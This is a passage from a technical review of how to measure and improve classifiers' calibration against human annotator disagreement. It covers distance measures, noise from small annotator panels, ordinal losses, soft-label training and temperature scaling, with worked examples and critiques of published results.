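Like ordinary cross-entropy, these measures ignore the order of a rating scale. Suppose that 62% of people rate a comment's offensiveness 1, 25% rate it 2 and 13% rate it 3. One model predicts 42%, 45% and 13%, and another predicts 42%, 25% and 33%. Both move 20 percentage points away from rating 1, the first to rating 2 and the second to rating 3. The second model's error is larger on the rating scale, but both models have a total variation distance of 0.20 from the human ratings and a soft Brier score of 0.08.

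Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, counts how much probability one has to move and how far. For ratings at equal steps, it is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative probabilities:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p, h) = \sum_{r=1}^{K-1} \left| \sum_{k=1}^{r} p_k - \sum_{k=1}^{r} h_k \right|$$

This gives 0.20 for the first model and 0.40 for the second. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition in predicting annotators' disagreement, uses this distance for rating scales and Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance, for its other datasets. On the rating scales, the competition measures how far probability moves by the difference between the positions of two ratings. This makes the step from "not offensive" to "mildly offensive" as large as the step from "mildly" to "very offensive", an assumption that critics of averaged ratings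 reject.

### Reliability and resolution

A model can have no binned error and still be uninformative. For example, a model might predict 80/20 for both a unanimous item and a 60/40 item from the earlier example. Both predictions fall into the same bin, where the average prediction and the average human share are 80%. Distributional ECE is therefore zero, and true-label ECE is zero apart from sampling error, but a user can't tell from the predictions which item annotators disagree on.

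To separate these properties, Kohli adapts a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced in 1973 for the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{BS}_{\text{soft}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k,j} n_{jk}(\bar p_{jk} - \bar h_{jk})^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k,j} n_{jk}(\bar h_{jk} - \bar h_k)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k,i} (h_{ik} - \bar h_k)^2}_{\text{fixed term}}$$

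Here $\bar h_k$ is the average human share of class $k$ over all items. Reliability measures the gap between predictions and human shares within bins, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the human shares differ between bins, so higher is better. The fixed term depends only on the data. The equation is exact if all predictions in a bin are equal, and approximate otherwise.

Three models for the two items show how the terms work.

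| Prediction for the 100/0 item | Prediction for the 60/40 item | Dist-ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Fixed term | Soft Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100/0 | 80/20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 100/0 | 60/40 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first model has a perfect distributional ECE, and the second does not. But the second has half the error on the soft Brier score, because its predictions distinguish the contested item from the clear one. A later correction could change its 80% prediction to 60% and leave its 100% prediction unchanged. A correction that uses only the probabilities can't fix the first model, because it gives both items the same probability and the correction must therefore return the same output for both.

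The fixed term measures how much human shares vary between items, not how much people disagree about each one, so Kohli's description of it as irreducible human disagreement is misleading. The term would be zero if every item split 60/40 in favour of the same label. It also does not limit how well a model can do, because a perfect model's resolution equals the fixed term and cancels it, as in the last row.

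### Entropy correlation

Entropy correlation tests more directly whether a model is uncertain about the right items. Formally, it is the Pearson correlation across items between the model's entropy and the annotators':

$$r = \operatorname{corr}_i\bigl(H(p_i),\, H(h_i)\bigr)$$

A correlation of 1 means that one entropy is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. In the two-item example, the model that predicts 80/20 for both items has the same entropy on each, so the correlation is undefined.

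Correlation ignores overall scale, so a model whose entropy is always half the human entropy gets a correlation of 1 even though it is far too certain. Entropy also ignores which label gets which share, so if people split 62 / 25 / 13 and the model predicts 13 / 25 / 62, the two entropies are the same. For reasons like these, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) reports both a correlation and a distance between distributions. It argues that the distance cannot fully replace the correlation, because a model can be further from the human distributions than another model and still be better at identifying the items that divide people.

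### The noise floor

All these measures treat the observed votes as the human label distribution, but the votes are a sample from it, so even a perfect model will not match them exactly. For the soft Brier score, one can calculate the error a perfect model would still have.

Let $q_k$ be the share of the whole population that would choose label $k$, and suppose that $m$ independent annotators label the item. The number who choose label $k$ follows a binomial distribution, so the observed share $h_k$ has an average of $q_k$ and a variance of $q_k(1-q_k)/m$. A perfect model predicts $q$, and its expected score is the sum of these variances:

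$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k} (q_k - h_k)^2 = \sum_k \frac{q_k(1-q_k)}{m} = \frac{1 - \sum_k q_k^2}{m}$$

For a 60/40 item with five annotators, this noise is $(1 - 0.36 - 0.16)/5 = 0.096$. With 100 annotators it is about 0.005. A model that wrongly predicts 80/20 for this item has a squared distance of 0.08 from the true distribution, so with five annotators the noise is larger than the model's error.

The noise adds the same amount to every model's expected score:

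$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k} (p_k - h_k)^2 = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 + \frac{1 - \sum_k q_k^2}{m}$$

Noise from using a limited number of annotators adds the same expected amount to every model's score, so it does not favour any model, but it makes improvements look smaller. If the noise adds 0.096 and a new method halves the squared distance from 0.08 to 0.04, the measured score falls from 0.176 to 0.136, a reduction of only 23%. With at least two annotators, one can estimate the noise on each item as $(1 - \sum_k h_k^2)/(m-1)$, where $h_k$ is the share of the item's $m$ annotators who chose class $k$, and subtract it.

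KL divergence has a similar floor, which for large panels is about $(K-1)/(2m)$ with $K$ labels and $m$ annotators. With three labels, it is 0.01 for 100 annotators and 0.05 for 20. Kohli trained a model on human distributions and found a KL divergence of 0.136 when scoring it against all 100 annotators. Training on 80 annotators and scoring against the other 20 gave 0.171. This rise of 0.035 is close to the 0.04 or so expected from the smaller panel alone.

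Small panels cause a more serious problem for total variation distance, because they can make a wrong prediction score better than the right one. Suppose an item truly splits 70/30 and five people label it. The correct prediction of 70% has an expected distance of 0.173 from the votes, while a prediction of 80% has an expected distance of 0.167. Baan and colleagues call their distance measure a proper scoring rule, but this holds only if the human distribution is known almost exactly. The problem is minor with the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI, but most datasets have only three to five, and overconfident predictions can then score better than correct ones.

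Entropy is also unreliable in small panels. With one annotator, the observed entropy is always zero, and with a few it is too low on average, so a perfect model appears too uncertain. Noise also limits the entropy correlation. Kohli compared the entropy of small samples of votes with the entropy of all 100 votes and found correlations of 0.44 for three annotators, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. A model that predicted the 100-vote distributions perfectly would score no higher against panels of those sizes, so a correlation of 0.4 could be close to the maximum on a dataset with three annotators per item but poor on one with twenty.

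### When two measures move in opposite directions

*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) reports a case in which temperature scaling improved one measure and worsened another. The study used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people using 28 emotion categories. Its model keeps RoBERTa fixed and trains only a final layer. A sampling method called SG-MCMC collects 30 plausible versions of this layer, and the model averages their predictions. The study compared this model with a single final layer, a layer that randomly switches off some inputs (dropout), and an ensemble of five layers. All the models below learned from human label distributions.

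They measured distance from the annotators with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(h, p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(h \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{h+p}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{h+p}{2}\right)$$

With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 to 1. ECE in this study uses the majority label.

| Model | Fitted $T$ | ECE before and after | JSD before and after |
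|---|---|---|---|
| SG-MCMC | 2.02 | 0.193 → 0.079 | 0.490 → 0.528 |
| Single layer | 0.70 | 0.085 → 0.095 | 0.534 → 0.482 |
| Dropout | 0.68 | 0.104 → 0.085 | 0.537 → 0.479 |
| Ensemble | 0.69 | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.527 → 0.470 |

For the SG-MCMC model, the adjustment reduced ECE by more than half but moved the predictions further from the annotators' votes. Inoshita and Ueno conclude that the two kinds of calibration are independent and that researchers should report both. Among the other models trained on human distributions, ECE and JSD moved in the same direction for the dropout model and the ensemble. The single layer's ECE became worse while its JSD improved, although Inoshita and Ueno write that the two measures moved in the same direction for all of these models.

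A simpler pattern in the table is that JSD improved for all three models that temperature scaling made more certain ($T$ below 1) and worsened for the one it made less certain. Small panels could produce this pattern. Three to five votes can cover only a few of the 28 labels, so the observed distributions are much more concentrated than a larger group's would be. Like total variation distance, JSD then favours predictions that are too sharp. For a 60/40 item with a single vote, expected JSD is lowest at a prediction of about 66% rather than 60%. The increase in JSD from 0.490 to 0.528 is therefore weak evidence that the model moved away from what people in general would say.

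KL divergence ranks the same models differently. Before temperature scaling, the SG-MCMC model had the lowest JSD but by far the highest KL divergence, 2.33 compared with 1.51 to 1.54 for the others. Lower values are better for both measures, so these results conflict, although Inoshita and Ueno describe the two measures as agreeing. They also found that the model gave almost no probability to some labels that a minority had chosen, at least on comments where the first annotators disagreed. Softening the predictions would raise those probabilities and could well reduce the KL divergence, but the comparison of results before and after temperature scaling uses only JSD to measure distance from the annotators.

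## The case for changing the training target

If aggregation removes annotators' disagreement before training begins, it makes sense to restore it in the training data. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) state this position most strongly in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, a version of their study of small classifiers. They argue that for a truly ambiguous item, the distribution of human labels is the correct answer, not a noisy measurement of a single correct label. On this view, a model trained on majority labels learns the wrong answer for such items, and a later correction can work only with what the model learned.

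Even Tao and colleagues, who develop corrections for finished models, accept part of this diagnosis. They show, under simplifying assumptions, that when the temperature is fitted to majority labels, the remaining error grows with annotators' disagreement. They conclude that the correction should use better labels, so the case for retraining needs a further reason to change the labels during training.

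### Where training stops

One reason comes from the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the logits. For a single item with target $q$ and logits $z$, cross-entropy can be written as

$$H(q, p) = \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j} - \sum_{k} q_k z_k$$

and its derivative with respect to one logit is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

The gradient for each logit is the prediction minus the target. A training step raises logits with negative gradients and lowers those with positive ones. The table shows the gradients for the item that splits 62 / 25 / 13, at the two predictions used earlier.

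| Prediction | Target | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 / 11 / 4 | Majority label | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 84 / 11 / 4 | Human distribution | 0.22 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| 63 / 23 / 14 | Majority label | −0.37 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 63 / 23 / 14 | Human distribution | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

When the model predicts 84 / 11 / 4, it is already more certain than the annotators. Training on the majority label still raises the logit for entailment, while training on the human distribution lowers it. At 63 / 23 / 14, the human distribution has almost no further effect, and its gradient reaches zero at exactly 62 / 25 / 13. The majority label's gradient never reaches zero on this item, because softmax cannot give a class exactly 100%. That gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain, so the logits grow more and more slowly until training ends or similar items with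 other labels limit their growth.

The gradient also affects which features the network learns. Suppose the network currently makes the same prediction for this item and for one on which every annotator chose entailment. Under majority labels, the two items have identical gradients at the logits, so their labels give the network no reason to distinguish them. Under human distributions, the gradients differ by exactly the difference between the two splits, which is 38 percentage points for entailment, 25 for neutral and 13 for contradiction. These gradients pass back through every trainable layer, so they can change the features the network extracts from the text. Temperature scaling does not change those features. This is the best theoretical reason to expect retraining to achieve something that a later correction cannot.

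### Training on the distribution of ratings

*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, listed on the website of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, applies the argument to Likert ratings (graded answers such as 1 to 5). It criticizes reducing these ratings to averages, coarser classes or yes/no cut-offs, and proposes training on the share of annotators who gave each rating. Across several subjective tasks, it reports closer agreement with the distributions of human ratings, better calibration, and predictions at least competitive with those of models trained on aggregated labels. Its strongest claim is that this training "substantially reduces the need for post-hoc calibration".

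The public abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the datasets or correction methods, so the size of that reduction is unknown. We should still expect some reduction. The last layer of a typical classifier can multiply all its logits by any constant, so ordinary training already fits this constant to whichever target the developer chose. If training converges, the best temperature on the training data is therefore close to 1. On new data, a distribution-trained model needs a different temperature mainly because it overfitted or its training stopped too early. A majority-trained model also needs one because its target was too extreme.

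Models trained on human label distributions sometimes still need correction afterwards. Inoshita and Ueno's models had all learned from human distributions, but their fitted temperatures were still well away from 1.

### Losses for ordered ratings

Two common alternatives to ordinary cross-entropy take account of the order of the ratings by comparing cumulative shares. Let $F_r(h)$ be the share of annotators who gave rating $r$ or lower, and $F_r(p)$ the probability that the model gives to those ratings. The squared earth mover's distance is

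$$L_{\text{EMD}^2} = \sum_{r=1}^{K-1} \bigl(F_r(p) - F_r(h)\bigr)^2$$

Cumulative cross-entropy treats each step of the scale as a separate yes/no question, "is the rating above $r$?", and adds up the losses:

$$L_{\text{cum}} = -\sum_{r=1}^{K-1} \Bigl[F_r(h) \log F_r(p) + \bigl(1 - F_r(h)\bigr) \log\bigl(1 - F_r(p)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Human labels for the earlier example comment split 62 / 25 / 13. For the predictions 42 / 45 / 13 and 42 / 25 / 33, the squared distance between the cumulative distributions is 0.04 and 0.08 respectively, and cumulative cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by 0.08 and 0.19. Both losses penalise the second prediction more because it moves probability to a more distant category, but both still reach their minimum only when the prediction matches the human distribution.

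When panels are small, leaving out the square can give overconfident predictions a lower average loss than the true split, as total variation distance also can. The squared version is lowest on average at the true split for any panel size, but its gradient almost vanishes when the model is very confident and wrong, which is when the gradient of cross-entropy is largest.

Zhang and Çöltekin, in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, compared such losses on three collections of online comments:

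- **Offensive language:** about 35,800 comments, with an average of four ratings each on a three-point scale.
- **Hate speech:** 5,990 comments, with about 11 ratings each on a three-point scale.
- **Toxicity:** about 106,000 comments, most with five ratings on a five-point scale.

They trained the same small network on fixed sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and changed only the loss. One version of the earth mover's loss added a penalty for errors in the average rating. They then compared the variance of each predicted distribution with the variance of the annotators' ratings. As baselines, they predicted the variance directly and trained a model on only the share of ratings above the midpoint. Each cell below gives the mean squared error (lower is better), then the rank correlation (higher is better).

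| Training loss | Offensive | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share above the midpoint | 0.218 / 0.344 | 0.275 / 0.435 | 2.203 / 0.290 |
| Variance only | 0.195 / 0.389 | 0.197 / 0.424 | 1.005 / 0.308 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.227 / 0.393 | 0.216 / 0.454 | 1.179 / 0.307 |
| Earth mover's distance and mean | 0.206 / 0.386 | 0.197 / 0.445 | 1.087 / 0.303 |
| Cumulative cross-entropy | 0.248 / 0.371 | 0.204 / 0.449 | 1.056 / 0.306 |
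| KL divergence | 0.251 / 0.372 | 0.206 / 0.445 | 1.061 / 0.298 |

With tens of thousands of comments, the choice among the distribution losses seems to matter little for predicting how much ratings vary. Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that KL divergence, the only one here that ignores the order of the ratings, performs worst, especially on the five-point scale, but the evidence for this is thin. On toxicity, its rank correlation is less than 0.01 below those of the other distribution losses, and its squared error is smaller than that of either earth mover's loss. On hate speech, all four losses have correlations between 0.445 and 0.454. Even the model that learned only the share of ratings above the midpoint comes close on two of the three datasets.

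The study measures variance, not calibration, and a model can predict the right variance with the wrong distribution. A second test, on polarised comments, used an opposition index, $2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$, which is 1 when half the annotators choose each end of the scale and 0 when no one chooses one of the ends. For comments with an index close to 1, the models predicted about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such comments were rare in training, that some of the opposition depends on who the annotators are, and that noise in small panels exaggerates it. Because of that noise, even a perfect model would predict lower values than those observed for these comments. If four people rate a comment on which the population splits 40 / 20 / 40, they will divide evenly between the two ends about 15% of the time, giving an observed index of 1 when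 the population's is 0.64.

### A loss that invents a middle position

Not every loss for ordered ratings has its minimum at the human distribution. Castagnos, Mihelich and Dognin (2022), in *A simple log-based loss function for ordinal text classification*, proposed the ordinal log loss, which penalises probability on each wrong rating according to its distance from the label:

$$L_{\text{OLL}}(p, y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} |k - y|^{\alpha} \log(1 - p_k)$$

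The loss sets the distance between neighbouring ratings to 1, and the recommended exponent $\alpha$ is 1.5. It was designed for items with one label each, where it reduces large errors. On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, 86.9% of its predictions fell within one grade of the label, compared with 85.2% for cross-entropy.

Its behaviour changes when annotators disagree. Castagnos and colleagues do not work out this case, but the calculation is short. Averaging the loss over an item's annotators gives

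$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log(1 - p_k), \qquad w_k = \sum_{y=1}^{K} h_y\, |k - y|^{1.5}$$

Suppose half the annotators rate a comment 1, half rate it 3 and nobody rates it 2. Each end of the scale is two steps from half the annotators, so its weight is $0.5 \times 2^{1.5} \approx 1.414$. The middle is one step from everyone, so its weight is 1. At the minimum, $w_k / (1 - p_k)$ must be the same for all three ratings. Since the three values of $1 - p_k$ add up to 2, each equals $2 w_k / 3.828$, and the best prediction is 26.1% / 47.8% / 26.1%. Its loss is 1.51, compared with 1.96 for the true split of 50% / 0% / 50%. A model that learned this task perfectly would therefore give its highest probability to a rating that nobody chose.

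The problem also affects less polarised items. The next table gives the prediction with the lowest loss for two items. One of the methods replaces each label with a distribution that falls off exponentially on either side of it. For this method, the table uses a decay rate of 2 and averages the distributions over the annotators. *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (Kasa, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes this method and the others.

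| Loss | Annotators split 50 / 0 / 50 | Annotators split 62 / 25 / 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50 / 0 / 50 | 62 / 25 / 13 |
| Squared earth mover's distance | 50 / 0 / 50 | 62 / 25 / 13 |
| Cumulative cross-entropy | 50 / 0 / 50 | 62 / 25 / 13 |
| Cross-entropy with spread labels | 44 / 12 / 44 | 57 / 28 / 15 |
| Ordinal log loss, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 26 / 48 / 26 | 55 / 45 / 0 |

On the second item, 13% of annotators found the comment very offensive, but ordinal log loss pushes the predicted probability of that top rating to zero, because it heavily penalizes probability placed far from the bottom rating, which most annotators chose.

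Kasa and colleagues nevertheless list ordinal log loss as a proper scoring rule and the spread labels as improper. They use a narrower definition, which requires only that the loss be lowest when the prediction puts 100% on an item's single label. Ordinal log loss meets that definition but fails the usual one, which requires the expected loss to be lowest when the prediction matches the distribution of labels, whatever that distribution is. They also count it as desirable for a prediction to have only one peak, although this is wrong for a comment that divides its readers into two camps. They report that models trained with ordinal log loss made single-peaked predictions on 80–90% of test items.

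*Adaptive Margin Ordinal Loss* (Kandel, 2026) proposes another remedy for predictions that cluster in the middle, a loss that adds a penalty for choosing the middle class. Kandel counted how often networks chose that class for items that belonged near either end of a scale, using data such as wine ratings with one label per item. Compared with cross-entropy, ordinal log loss lowered this rate from 33% to 25% for white wines but raised it from 23% to 25% for red wines, a difference within the variation between runs. Kandel's loss lowered the rate on all four datasets, but Kandel acknowledges that it is not strictly proper either, so its probabilities are not guaranteed to match people's.

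*Beyond Averages* (Benito-Santos and Ghajari, 2025) has already applied ordinal log loss to disagreement, using it to train a language model on individual ratings of how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 0 to 5. The paper uses an exponent of 1.5 but replaces the unit distances with distances based on how often annotators used each rating. These distances grow with the square of the number of ratings in between. On a three-point scale whose ratings are equally common, the two ends are four times as far apart as neighbours. This makes the pull towards the middle even stronger, and the best prediction for a 50 / 0 / 50 split becomes 11 / 78 / 11.

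Their results are consistent with this. The average earth mover's distance from the annotators' ratings was 0.0342 for the model trained on individual ratings and 0.0311 for one trained on average ratings, whose single output they turned into a bell curve. On the third of sentence pairs with the most disagreement, the gap was wider, at 0.0564 against 0.0481. Temperature scaling reduced the first model's overall distance to 0.0296, the best result in the study. However, the bell curves and the temperatures both varied with each test item's most common rating and level of disagreement, which are known only from its annotators. The uncorrected model did not use this information. The comparison therefore cannot establish that the loss caused the first model's larger distance, but it does show that keeping every rating is not enough by itself.

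### Experiments that change only the labels

The direct evidence for distribution training comes from experiments that hold the model fixed and vary the target. In *Don't waste a single annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) built soft labels from annotators' confidence, second choices and disagreement. Classifiers trained on these labels were more accurate and better calibrated even on a test set with one label per item, so the benefit does not depend on scoring models against human distributions.

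Singh and colleagues isolated the effect of the target more strictly. They used large, frozen pretrained networks to turn each text or photograph into a list of numbers, then trained only two-layer classifiers on those numbers, one with majority labels and the other with human label distributions. They searched the same range of training settings for both, chose the best settings for each, and repeated the training ten times. They used ChaosNLI, 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs sampled to cover all levels of disagreement, and POPQUORN, a collection of 3,700 texts, each rated for politeness by about seven people.

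| Dataset | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, human distributions | Reduction | Accuracy, majority labels and human distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H subset | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 78.5% and 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 51.8% and 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 52.0% and 52.0% |

The improvement in KL divergence is statistically significant on all three datasets, and accuracy does not fall. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but the three reductions average about 20%, and 32% matches only the result for the photographs. The POPQUORN result is probably better than it looks, because with five classes and seven annotators, sampling noise makes up a considerable part of both scores. ChaosNLI has 100 annotators per item, so noise cannot explain its smaller gain. The classifier trained on label distributions was still far from matching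 the annotators' distributions on that dataset, perhaps because its frozen features were never adapted to the task and contain little information about what divides people.

Many comparisons of this kind are confounded because researchers who collect new annotations also correct old mistakes. If an image was originally labeled "4" and most of the new annotators see a 9, a model trained on the new distribution will improve partly because the top label is now right. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that earlier work, including that of Peterson and colleagues, did not separate the effect of correcting labels from the effect of using the full distribution. Their experiment does so with three training targets: the original labels, the majority labels from new annotations, and the full distributions of those same annotations. Comparing results for the first two measures the effect of the corrections,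 and comparing results for the last two measures the value of the distribution.

The researchers selected 3,045 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and 2,484 synthetic digits that another team made by blending two digits into one image. Both sets had many more difficult images than usual. For each image, about six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. In the main version of the human distribution, an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes". The new majority label differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the synthetic ones. The researchers then trained three small networks, six times for each target. The results below are for LeNet, the most capable of the three, on test images that annotators did not label unanimously.

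| Measure | Original labels | New majority labels | New human distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, handwritten | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence, synthetic | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy, handwritten | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy, synthetic | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

For the handwritten digits, correcting the labels accounts for a little over a third of the total improvement in KL divergence, and using distributions accounts for the rest. For the synthetic digits, the proportions are roughly reversed, because so many of the original labels disagreed with what people saw. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore overstate the benefit of soft labels, though it remains large for both sets of digits. On handwritten digits that annotators labelled unanimously, LeNet's KL divergence was about 0.18 whichever target it was trained on. The gain came from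 the digits people disagreed about, as the gradient argument predicts.

Pavlovic and colleagues also correlated LeNet's confidence in each handwritten digit with the share of annotators who had been unsure about it, using the last five epochs of longer training runs. The rank correlation was −0.70 after training on human distributions and −0.47 after training on majority labels, which means the distributions made the network's uncertainty more like people's. The synthetic digits came with probability distributions produced by another model, and training on those gave a correlation of only −0.09, so soft labels do not help if their uncertainty differs from people's.

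They conclude that about six careful annotations per image are enough for a substantial gain, far fewer than the 50 or so in CIFAR-10H. Each of their annotators judged ten digits separately and could express doubt, which gives more information than a single vote. With ordinary votes on sentence pairs, Kohli finds that about ten annotators are enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, but that entropy correlation needs 20 to 50.

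### From digits to opinions

Evidence from digits may not carry over to opinions. When people disagree about a badly written 4, the cause is visible in the image, and a network can learn that an open loop at the top goes with some votes for 9. A single annotator may also feel torn between the two. When people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, each annotator may be sure, and the disagreement may depend on their politics or experience, which the text does not contain. Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that they studied purely perceptual ambiguity in small networks. Singh and colleagues' results on politeness and inference are closer to matters of opinion, and the improvements were about half as large as on photographs.

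A second weakness is that neither study reports a majority-trained model with a fitted temperature. This matters a great deal for KL divergence, which rises sharply when a model gives near-zero probability to a label that some annotators chose. Suppose 20% of annotators choose a label to which an overconfident model gives 0.1%. That label contributes $0.2 \times \log(0.2/0.001) \approx 1.06$ to the divergence. If a higher temperature raises the probability to 5%, the contribution falls to 0.28, even though the model has learned nothing new about the item. Some of the fall from 1.66 to 0.67 on handwritten digits could well come from softer predictions alone. The correlations with human doubt are better evidence for distribution training, because applying a single temperature to every prediction changes the ranking of items much less than it changes KL divergence.

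Newer training methods leave the same question open. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trains several models together on labels drawn repeatedly from the pooled annotations. On ConvAbuse, a set of conversations labelled for abuse, this reduced the cross-entropy against annotators' distributions by 78% compared with a single distribution-trained model. Cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the annotators' own distributions, so at least 78% of the single model's loss was avoidable, and the model was evidently badly miscalibrated despite being trained on soft labels. Averaging several models usually softens their predictions, and temperature scaling might have achieved part of the same improvement, but none of the four baselines used it. Bisharat and colleagues did include a recalibrated baseline in their study of Instagram comments, and distribution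 training reduced the total variation distance that remained after recalibration only from 0.233 to 0.228.

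## The case for recalibrating a finished model

Researchers who favour recalibration accept that majority labels exaggerate how much people agree, but they dispute that the model must be retrained to fix this. Temperature scaling normally uses majority labels for its held-out items too, so it repeats the mistake made in training. Replacing those few labels with labels that record disagreement takes much less annotation than relabelling the training set, and it should correct most of the error if the model's main fault is overconfidence.

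Theory partly supports this view. In the simplest case that Cheng and colleagues analyse, majority vote inflates a classifier's weights, and a single temperature can undo this. But majority vote also makes the relative sizes of the weights harder to learn. The variance of their estimates falls roughly in proportion to $1/m$ when a model learns from all $m$ annotators' labels, but only to $1/\sqrt{m}$ when it learns from majority labels. Sixteen annotators therefore reduce the variance about 16-fold if the model uses all their labels, but only about fourfold if it uses the majority labels. A temperature cannot remove this extra variance, though more training items can reduce it.

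### A correction that makes the model worse

Tao and colleagues show that ordinary temperature scaling fails on simulated data. They scatter points on a plane in three clusters. Annotators all agree on the labels in the two outer clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose label 1 and 30% choose label 2, so the majority label is always 1. The researchers train a small neural network on the majority labels, then fit a temperature to the majority labels of held-out points.

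The fitted temperature is 0.62, which multiplies every logit by about 1.6 and makes the network more certain. As a result, majority-label ECE falls from 3.25% to 1.11%, while true-label ECE, which uses a random annotator's label, rises from 6.26% to 9.64%. If the clusters are equally large, the corrected network's true-label ECE is almost as high as that of a classifier that always predicts the majority label with complete certainty. That classifier would score 10%, because it would be 30 percentage points too confident on a third of the points.

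Two other standard corrections fail in the same way. Platt scaling, which here gives each class its own multiplier and offset, leaves a true-label ECE of 9.70%. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at similar confidences, leaves 9.65%. For all three methods, most of the remaining error is in the middle cluster.

### Why the fitted temperature is too low

The first of Tao and colleagues' two main propositions is that a temperature fitted to majority labels is lower than one fitted to human label distributions. For the example item with logits of 3, 1 and 0, cross-entropy against the majority label keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, but cross-entropy against the human split of 62 / 25 / 13 is lowest when $T$ is close to 2. When the calibration set contains many such items, their majority labels lower the shared temperature, and only items that the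 model gets wrong raise it.

Tao and colleagues prove this for a group of contested items with the same majority label, on the assumption that the model already gives that label more probability than the share of annotators who chose it. The direction of the bias also follows from a weaker condition. For an item with logits $z$, majority label $y$ and human label distribution $h$, the two losses differ by

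$$H(h, p_T) - \bigl(-\log p_{T,y}\bigr) = \frac{1}{T}\Bigl(z_y - \sum_k h_k z_k\Bigr)$$

where $p_T$ is the prediction at temperature $T$. The bracket is the majority label's logit minus the average logit of the labels that annotators chose. On the example item it is $3 - 2.11 = 0.89$. If it is positive on average over the calibration set, as it will be for any model that usually ranks the majority label first, the human distributions add a penalty that grows with $1/T$. The average loss is convex in $1/T$, so this penalty moves the best $1/T$ down and the best temperature up.

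A temperature that is too low can still be better than none. In the simulation it did harm because it was below 1, which happens when a network is too uncertain about the majority labels. Large networks are usually too confident about them. Tao and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and dataset, and in every one the temperature fitted to majority labels was above 1 and reduced true-label ECE. In practice, the usual result is an incomplete correction.

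The second proposition is that the remaining error grows as annotators disagree more. It assumes that a larger spread of votes means a smaller share for the majority label, and that the model is about equally confident whether or not people disagree. For example, if the model is 95% confident on two items, and 90% of people choose the majority label on one but only 60% do on the other, the errors are 5 and 35 percentage points.

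The second assumption is the weak one, because models may be less confident on harder items. The researchers acknowledge this but suggest that the result would still hold. That isn't always true. If the confidence fell to 65% on the more contested item, both errors would be 5 points. In their CIFAR-10H results, however, the error did grow, from about 2 percentage points on nearly unanimous images to about 18 on images whose vote entropy was around half the maximum. On ChaosNLI, where nearly every item is contested, it was between 19 and 25 points throughout.

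### The gap in nine trained models

Dogah measured the soft-label calibration gap, which is how much higher (worse) a model's soft Brier score is when its temperature is fitted to majority labels rather than to human label distributions. The study covered nine configurations, with three training runs for each: three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10H, and three language models on each of ChaosNLI's two parts.

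The gap was positive in all nine, averaging 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. Isotonic regression, which replaces the single temperature with a rising step function for each class, gave similar or larger gaps for language and equally small ones for images. The table gives the language results. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the majority-fitted temperature and the second for the distribution-fitted one.

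| Model and source of the pairs | Accuracy | Soft Brier score | Majority-label ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 74.8% | 0.184 → 0.140 | 0.091 → 0.130 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 71.2% | 0.206 → 0.156 | 0.108 → 0.099 |
| BERT-large, SNLI | 53.4% | 0.318 → 0.265 | 0.155 → 0.060 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 50.1% | 0.302 → 0.169 | 0.241 → 0.041 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 53.1% | 0.284 → 0.165 | 0.204 → 0.054 |
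| BERT-large, MNLI | 52.3% | 0.232 → 0.158 | 0.149 → 0.054 |

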